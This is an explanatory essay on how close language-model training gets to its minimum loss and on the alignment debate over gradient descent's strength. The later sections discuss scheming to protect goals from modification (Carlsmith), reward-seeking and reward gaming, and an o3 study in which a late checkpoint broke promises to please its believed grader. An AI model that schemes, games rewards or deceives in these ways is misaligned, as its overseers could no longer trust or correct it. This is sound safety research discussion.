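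Brief spikes seem to have a different cause. Chen and colleagues produced them in models whose normalization layers had no trainable scale. In one spike, the model had to complete the word "Commandery" and gave an unrelated ending a score of 782, for a loss of 610 on that token. Replacing the preceding token with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. Ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well overall. Adding the trainable scales removed the spikes in all five pairs of otherwise identical runs, which is good evidence that the normalization mattered but doesn't show how.

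All these experiments used small models, and Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate above normal levels to provoke failures. They acknowledge that spikes in larger models under ordinary settings may have other causes. The K2 Team's evidence about causes in the 375-billion-parameter model is only correlational.

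## How close language-model pretraining comes to its minimum

A pretraining run that gets past its loss spikes still ends with a loss well above zero. According to *K2-Horizon*, the loss of the 375-billion-parameter model averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent for the correct next token. Much of this loss may be unavoidable, unlike in the random-label experiments, where a positive final loss meant that either the network could not fit the labels or training had failed to find a fit.

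### Text is partly unpredictable

If four words are equally likely to come next in a sentence, the best possible predictor gives each a probability of one quarter. Its average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, however large the network is. The loss floor is the average of this unavoidable loss over all text.

A network can push its loss on the training text below the floor set by the text's inherent unpredictability only by memorizing. It has little opportunity to memorize during pretraining, because most of the text appears only once or a few times. Even a network with unlimited memory could not reach a training loss of exactly zero. Documents start with different words after the same marker, so no network can predict the first word of all of them.

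The minimum loss also depends on the data. When the K2 Team changed the data mix for phase 2, the loss rose to an average of 1.10 over the first 100 steps, though restarting the optimizer may have contributed. The loss ended phase 2 at 0.98, still higher than at the end of phase 1, even though the model had trained on another 8 trillion tokens. A lower final loss therefore does not show that one run came closer to its minimum than another unless both used the same data.

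### Could the model have memorized the rest?

By a rough estimate, the model could not have stored everything it failed to predict. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 375 billion parameters can store about 1.35 trillion bits. A loss of 0.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token equals about 1.3 bits. Over 15 trillion tokens, this adds up to about 19.5 trillion bits, some 14 times what the model could store. Using its whole capacity to memorize the unexplained part of its training text would lower the loss by only 0.09 bits per token, from 0.90 to about 0.84 nats.

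The capacity figure comes from small dense models, in which every parameter is used in every prediction, so it may not apply exactly to a sparse mixture of experts like K2. It is also a lower bound, because better weights might hold more. But even at 32 bits per parameter, the precision at which the weights are stored during training, the limit would be 12 trillion bits.

The estimate rules out reaching zero loss by memorization alone. But 0.9 may still be well above the minimum, because some of the 19.5 trillion bits may follow patterns that a better set of weights could predict.

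### What a fitted floor measures

Researchers usually estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fit the formula

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow, which leaves E as the estimated floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists published fits of this kind and gives E = 1.69 for the study that introduced the formula. The K2 model's loss is only about half as large. This is no contradiction, because the two studies used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

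Even for a single data set, the fit determines E poorly. For example, the curves 1.8 + 1.2/x^0.2 and 2.1 + 0.9/x^0.3, where x is a model's size relative to the smallest one tested, differ by at most 0.02 as x goes from 1 to 30. Their values of E, however, differ by 0.3.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, ran into this problem with models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, also a 30-fold range. They fitted the formula separately for five optimizers, and E ranged from 1.80 to 2.11. If E measured only the unpredictability of the text, it would be the same for all five. They call the separate fits ill-conditioned because very different coefficients fit the same runs almost equally well.

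A more precise fit would still not show the lowest loss an architecture can attain, because every data point comes from a network trained by gradient descent. If training always missed a pattern that would lower the loss by 0.1 when learned, E would be 0.1 too high and the formula would fit just as well. If larger networks missed less, the A/Nᵃ term would include the shortfall instead.

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simplified model in which only the network's output weights are trainable. Training is then a linear regression, which a computer can solve almost exactly. They compared this direct solution with 2,000 steps of gradient descent at several network sizes. On data whose statistics resemble those of language, the test loss fell with network size N as 1/N^0.31 for the direct solution and as 1/N^0.12 for gradient descent,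 with a margin of error of 0.07 on the second exponent. At these rates, making the network 25 times larger divides the loss by 2.7 with the direct solution but by only 1.5 with gradient descent, so someone who saw only the gradient descent results would underestimate what the larger networks can do.

This problem is convex, so gradient descent would eventually reach the minimum. Volkova and colleagues also derive the three-term formula from a convex model, in which the loss is the sum of an irreducible part, a part due to limited size and a part due to unfinished optimization. Neither model allows training to get stuck permanently, as it may have for the transformers that failed to learn multiplication.

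### Better optimizers on the same network

Training the same network on the same data with another optimizer gives more direct evidence. If the loss ends lower, the first optimizer cannot have reached the minimum. The usual baseline is AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. The main alternatives, Muon and SOAP, treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately. Muon breaks the averaged gradient of a matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. If two directions have strengths of 10 and 0.1, both become 1, so training also makes progress where the gradient is weak. SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates that follow the correlations between gradients.

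*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports these losses on held-out text:

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| 350 million | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
| 760 million | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |

For the largest model, Muon's loss is 1.4 percent lower than AdamW's, and SOAP's is 2 percent lower. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that because loss falls slowly as compute increases, a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in compute.

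Researchers disagree about whether other optimizers keep their advantage over AdamW in larger models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned eleven optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much data as the best optimizer at about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. They also found that many earlier claims relied on a poorly tuned baseline. In a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small model, changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Qiu and colleagues attribute the shrinking advantage to settings that don't suit larger models. When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay appropriately with model size, Muon, SOAP and a related method kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

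Other estimates are higher. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a chosen loss, and 2.01 times as much as a modified Muon. Volkova and colleagues found that each training token under Muon and SOAP was as effective as 1.4 to 2.6 tokens under AdamW, depending on the architecture and data. Their comparison assumes the same floor for every optimizer, so it cannot show whether the floors differ.

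Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia ran the largest comparison, reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter one on 1 trillion. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both, and on the larger model it used twice the batch size and therefore far fewer updates. In tests of the larger model, Muon's average score was higher than AdamW's in coding (63.5 versus 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 versus 84.0).

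Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The Nvidia runs are evidence against this, but not decisive, because Khona and colleagues matched the size of the updates across optimizers instead of tuning each one separately, and they used very large batches, which suit Muon.

Muon also uses more computation per step. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests on small models with equal data, but that AdamW did better on language when both had equal time. The extra computation affects how efficiently Muon trains, but not whether lower losses exist.

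Together, these results show that AdamW typically stops at least 1 or 2 percent above a loss that the same network can reach with the same data. Much of this gap comes from slower training, since AdamW can often reach that lower loss with more data. The full distance to the minimum could be larger. Different optimizers end at similar losses, which may be because they are all close to the minimum, or because they all start from random weights, follow the same local gradients and miss the same better solutions.

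### Training on the same text many times

When a model trains for many passes on a small amount of text, the gap between its training loss and expected loss can grow. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. With standard settings, too many passes or parameters raised the loss on held-out text, which they attribute to overfitting.

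Much stronger weight decay prevented this, with the best values between 0.8 and 3.2 compared with the usual 0.1. With 8 or 16 passes over the data, the held-out loss then fell steadily as the models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The limit for infinitely large models, estimated from a fitted curve, was 3.43.

Kim and colleagues then got below this limit without larger networks by averaging the outputs of several independently trained 300-million-parameter models. Three models were enough to reach a loss below 3.43. The estimated limit for infinitely many models was 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for averaging many models. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter network to imitate eight of these models, and its loss was below 3.43 too.

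A 300-million-parameter network has weights that achieve lower held-out loss than the limit extrapolated for infinitely large networks trained the ordinary way. The fitted limit therefore described one training procedure rather than the architecture. In the multiplication experiments, too, a different training method found better weights for the same transformer. Here, however, the improvement is in held-out loss, and it came from using scarce data better. Strong weight decay normally makes the training examples harder to fit, so the result does not show that ordinary training failed to minimize the training loss.

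*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports further reductions in held-out loss from adjusting the batch size, dividing the text into training sequences differently on each pass, and using the same weights to read and to predict tokens.

Heavy regularization does not help ordinary pretraining in the same way. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget when models were trained on each text once. With repeated data, the higher weight decay reduced the estimated strength of overfitting by about 70 percent and eventually gave the lower loss.

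### Loss curves that coincide

The loss curves of models of different sizes can look almost identical after rescaling. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) describes this for the ratio

(L(t) − L\*) / (L(T) − L\*),

where L(t) is the loss after t steps, T is the length of the run and L\* is the estimated floor. For suitably trained models, a plot of this ratio against t/T gives nearly the same curve at every size. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that larger language models show the same agreement if three things stay fixed: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the share of the run over which weight decay erases old updates. *Universal scaling law* (2026) proposes a formula for the shared curve, motivated by convex optimization.

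The K2 Team found that the loss curves of four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, agreed closely when each was divided by its final value. This division forces the curves to match at the end, but they need not match earlier. Dividing without first subtracting a floor can still hide real differences. Suppose the floor is 0.8, and over the second half of training one model's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and another's from 1.1 to 1.0. The halfway losses are 1.11 and 1.10 times the final losses, which look nearly equal. Measured above the floor, they are 2.0 and 1.5 times the final losses.

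Engineers can use this agreement to notice problems early by comparing a run in progress with the expected curve. But it does not show that the runs end near the minimum. Rescaling removes the final loss, so the curves would also coincide if every run ended 10 percent above the lowest loss its network could reach. A training procedure can miss the same solutions every time, as ordinary training did with both sizes of transformer in the multiplication experiments.

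### Fine-tuning on small data sets

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples, often for many passes, and the training loss then commonly gets close to zero. The storage estimate shows why this is possible. Suppose the set contains 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and the model starts with a loss of 1 nat per token. The answers then contain about 7 million bits of information that the model can't yet predict. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits, about 3,500 times as much. Even a small adapter with 10 million trainable weights could hold the answers at the 2 to 3.4 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured.

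Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text also memorize it until their capacity is full, and only then rely more on general patterns. A fine-tuning set is usually far too small to fill a model's capacity, whereas a pretraining corpus far exceeds it. However, enough capacity does not guarantee that a model will fit its data. The 12-layer transformer that failed to learn multiplication, for example, probably had room to memorize its training answers.

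## The dispute over gradient descent as a strong or weak optimizer

Engineers care about the last percent or two of a model's loss because removing it takes a lot of compute. Writers on AI risk care because they want to know whether one can predict what a trained system will do by asking what would score best on its training objective. This is sensible if training reliably gets near the best score, but if training stops at the first adequate solution it reaches, one also has to know which solutions lay along its path.

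Much of this concern goes back to edge instantiation, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the worry that a powerful search will satisfy a stated goal in an extreme way that nobody wanted. For example, a machine told to maximize the number of smiling faces might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiles. The highest score on an imperfect measure often lies far from the ordinary cases its designers had in mind.

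The chance that a search exploits a flaw in its score depends on how it searches. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and the score is a fair guide to quality for all but one, which exploits a flaw and scores highest. A search that tries 1,000 plans at random finds the exploit in about one run in a thousand, while a search that tries every plan always finds it. Gradient descent starts from one plan and makes small changes that improve the score, so it may find the exploit quickly if such changes lead there, or never if they don't.

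Searching for higher scores on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, can do harm long before the search reaches an optimum. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) counts any search that tends to move towards higher proxy scores, such as SGD, as "optimizing" the proxy. The paper proves that if every randomized way of behaving is possible, some change in behavior raises the proxy score and lowers the score on the real goal, unless one of these scores is constant or both rank all behavior identically. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would make that change.

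Training searches for weights with a low loss, and the resulting network may also search for plans when people use it. These two searches are easy to confuse. Weak training could still produce a strong planner whose goal differs from the training objective. The danger of edge instantiation would then remain, but it would apply to the planner's goal, which nobody specified.

### Turner's argument about reward

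The best-known exchange on this subject concerns reinforcement learning, where a network acts and a person or program scores the result with a number called the reward. Each update makes the better-scoring actions more likely. The network's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that trained systems generally don't optimize for reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, the update doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward. The robot may later learn that a button triggers the reward, but by then it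 cares about trash. Pressing the button would change what it cares about, so it has a reason not to press it.

So one can't infer that training yields a system that pursues X just because the objective rewards X. Turner's other example is evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes without producing people who care mainly about that. Theorems guarantee that some reinforcement learning algorithms reach an optimal policy, but only for learners that keep trying every action. Turner compares this to how someone who never tries cocaine doesn't get hooked, however rewarding it would be.

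### Christiano's reply and the question of exploration

The main reply came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies and that trained policies are probably not purely optimizers of anything. But he argued that if model A gets a lower loss than model B, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce A, even though training could get stuck. He also argued that a system that understands its situation will tend to score better by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, since real reward signals never match the intended task perfectly.

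Christiano also asked why, on Turner's view, a language model would ever learn to use the meanings of words, since a network with random weights contains no thoughts about meaning to reinforce. Turner conceded that gradient descent builds new abilities from noise. But he answered that in supervised learning the gradient points towards the right answer whatever the network currently does, while in reinforcement learning the policy learns only from what it has tried.

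Turner illustrated this with an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, worth a reward of 1, and now has access to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. We can put this in a formula. Let the agent enter the maze with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only weight. The expected reward is J = 100p + (1 − p), and its slope is

dJ/dθ = 99 · p(1 − p).

The slope is about 25 when p is one half and about 0.0001 when p is one in a million. J rises with θ everywhere, so training can't get stuck in a local optimum. But when p is one in a million and each update uses 1,000 attempts, only about one update in a thousand will include a blueberry. An almost flat slope is enough to stop progress, as with the parity functions, which training failed to learn at 30 bits.

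Turner added that an agent able to foresee the blueberry's effect on its own goals might deliberately avoid the maze. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, found this bizarre, because an agent that can predict this effect can also predict the reward. Cannell expected EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, to go for the blueberry. Turner replied that long before anyone knew about reward circuits in the brain, people avoided vices because they knew vices were self-reinforcing.

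Cannell's reply seems right for agents that choose plans by predicted reward, since they already use reward as a criterion. It is less convincing for a language model trained by directly adjusting the probabilities of its actions, which has no built-in component that uses reward this way.

Christiano doubted that exploration was the obstacle, because reward and task completion diverge even in ordinary attempts. Turner said that an agent forced to seize its own reward would indeed become a reward optimizer. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a policy starts with some tendency to act on thoughts about reward. In 2025 Turner added a note to the essay, admitting to having missed in 2022 that pretraining on human text could supply such thoughts from the start, and that training on human feedback might well reinforce them.

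### Global, local and greedy

Cannell made the most direct case that SGD is a strong optimizer, arguing that overparameterization, momentum and dropout make it a powerful global optimizer in practice. "Powerful" here means that it finds near-optimal solutions with much less computation than other methods, with or without a guarantee. Cannell pointed out that any random search that keeps its best result will eventually find the optimum.

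That last point proves very little, because random guessing would need around 10³⁰¹ attempts even for a network with 1,000 weights where only the signs matter. A critic in the same discussion objected that whether a search is global depends on the landscape as well as the method, since plain hill-climbing finds the optimum on a simple enough landscape. This fits the evidence better. SGD does look global on overparameterized networks, which fit random labels and provably converge when very wide. It also looks global on student networks with two more neurons than their teacher, none of which failed. But it left transformers at about 1 percent accuracy on multiplication when the same network could reach 100 percent. Cannell thought more elaborate optimizers tended only to match SGD's overall speed, but in pretraining Muon and SOAP have since reached a loss one or two percent lower than that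 of AdamW, a relative of SGD.

Edouard Harris took the opposite approach in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, by asking what gradient descent itself optimizes. Gradient descent stops wherever the update is zero, which includes spurious local minima and saddle points as well as global minima. Two runs with different starting weights can therefore both bring the gradient to zero but end at different losses. Harris proposed that the gradient was the method's "true objective", and that adding neurons helps by bringing this objective into line with the loss, without making gradient descent more capable.

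Harris later conceded that the formula for the true objective was wrong. A more basic problem is that gradient descent does not minimize the length of the gradient, as the two-weight network f = w₁w₂x shows. At (0.1, 0.1), close to the saddle point, the gradient has a length of 0.14. Gradient descent moves from there to (0.5, 0.5), where the length is 0.53, on its way to a global minimum. If it were minimizing the gradient, it would go to the saddle instead. A commenter suggested talking about stable equilibria, which avoids this problem. Harris's underlying point still holds, because the weights can stop changing without the loss being low. Wang's theorem for whole transformers likewise guarantees a small gradient but not a small loss.

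Thane Ruthenis, also writing in 2022, blamed the greedy updates, which take the largest improvement available at each step. Early in training, a network cannot yet represent the concept that its objective depends on, so the updates install crude rules based on whatever it can detect. By the time the network can represent the concept, these rules have already removed most of the loss, and replacing them would gain little. Under cross-entropy, for example, the gradient at the output scores is only a fiftieth as large when the network gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent as when it gives it 50 percent.

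Gradient descent's greedy path evidently affects the outcome in some cases, as with the transformers that stalled on multiplication. But networks don't always stay at a crude early solution. Those that had memorized sparse parities sometimes learned the rule much later.

Ruthenis wanted training to be less greedy. A commenter objected that this could make things worse, because a stronger optimizer is an improvement only if people would be happy with the optimum. The available data reflect what human judges approved of, which differs from what is good, and the optimum on such data may be a system that models its judges and deceives them. Some plans for aligning AI rely on SGD stopping at a simpler, more human understanding of the task before it reaches that optimum.

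### The nearest goal that earns full reward

In a 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith gives an argument that combines SGD's strength with its locality. Suppose a model comes to understand that it is being trained while its goals still earn less than the maximum reward. SGD then keeps changing the model until the reward is as high as possible. The model could earn that reward if it wanted what its developers want, wanted reward itself, or had almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would protect that goal from modification. Because this last group is so large, Carlsmith suggests that one of its members may be the nearest to the model's existing goals.

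The argument works only if the optimizer is strong enough to reach full reward and local enough to stop at the nearest goal that earns it. Gradient descent behaved this way in the toy problem with two live units, where it ended at the closest perfect fit, and it comes close to doing so in lazy wide networks. There is no such guarantee for networks whose features change during training.

The inference from "many" to "near" is shaky. If one group of goals is 1,000 times larger than another and all the goals are scattered at random, the nearest goal belongs to the larger group with a probability of 99.9 percent. But in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the larger group's nearest member is typically only about 0.7 percent closer. Any systematic reason for the intended goal to lie nearby, such as pretraining on text full of human values, could easily outweigh that advantage. This is only a rough picture,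 because real solutions form surfaces rather than scattered points. Carlsmith also raises the difficulty that SGD works in small steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and a half-formed long-term goal may not improve it.

### From a low loss to behavior

A global minimum of the training loss fixes a network's outputs only on the training data, so even a perfectly strong optimizer would leave its behavior on other inputs undecided. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for getting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Running right works perfectly when the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so more optimization on those levels would not have corrected the behavior.

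Christiano's principle does not distinguish between solutions with equal loss. For example, a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader approves of behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. The principle does apply when the grader makes mistakes, because the two models then earn different rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would all lead a model to perform as well as possible in training. Which one the model learns depends on where training starts, the path it takes and how easily the network can represent each motivation. Turner says we should study these factors.

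Weak optimization can also produce bad solutions. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the well-known example of a game-playing boat that spins in place because this earns a high reward. The boat has no concept of reward. Training presumably found this shortcut because it was close to what the boat was already doing. A weak search protects against extreme solutions that are far from anything the system has tried, but not against flawed solutions close to its current behavior.

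The search that produces a trained network may also be stronger than gradient descent alone, because people choose the architecture, change the data and discard runs that go wrong. The K2 Team, for example, rolled back training 40 times. When people can recognize a better result, they can get training past points where it would have got stuck, or where steps too large for the local curvature would have made it diverge. In a smaller-scale example, sparse networks trained on their own missed good weights that gradual pruning of a full network had found.

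### What reinforcement learning selects

By 2026, researchers had started to measure which habits spread during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and success. In the paper's simulations, each action either had a trait or lacked it, and the reward depended on a separate quality. Traits correlated with the reward still became more common. A trait that no action had could not spread, however useful it would have been.

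For a trait with frequency p, the covariance with reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between actions with and without the trait, which is the same expression as the slope in the blueberry example. Christiano's point concerns the difference in reward, and Turner's concerns p. Because the two are multiplied, a trait spreads only if it sometimes appears and is linked to reward.

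Results from real training runs agree with this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favors it to predict how the behavior will change. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains in reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. In this account, reward rises as long as a model's attempts at the same prompt earn different rewards, and it levels off at about what the best of several attempts could already achieve. This makes reinforcement learning look fairly local. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should influence which motivations a model tries out, since the reward can evaluate only those. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasizes the starting point and describes rich-get-richer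 dynamics.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reward-seeking is among the habits that spread. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. If a model ignores its grader, swapping the documents should not make it follow the grader's supposed preference.

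In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Comparisons between authorities other than the grader changed relatively little.

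This is fairly strong evidence against expecting reward to stay a minor concern of trained systems, at least for this model. It doesn't refute the mechanism Turner described, because a pretrained model can already think about graders and training can then reinforce those thoughts. The test also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

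The result may not extend to every model. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). However, Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, thinks current models fairly consistently become reward-seekers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks might be one such pressure, and could also explain some of the difference between o3 and Olmo 3. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominate even if it starts very rare. Turner's 2022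 essay had already mentioned this possibility.

A general strategy could overtake specialized ones that start out far more common, even if training never comes near the maximum reward. Suppose each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in one environment, a specialized strategy and a general one have both grown about 21,000-fold. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each specialized strategy grows only 2.7-fold, while the general one still grows 21,000-fold. The general strategy would then overtake the others even if it started out a thousand times rarer than each of them. This calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the rest, which may not be true of real models.
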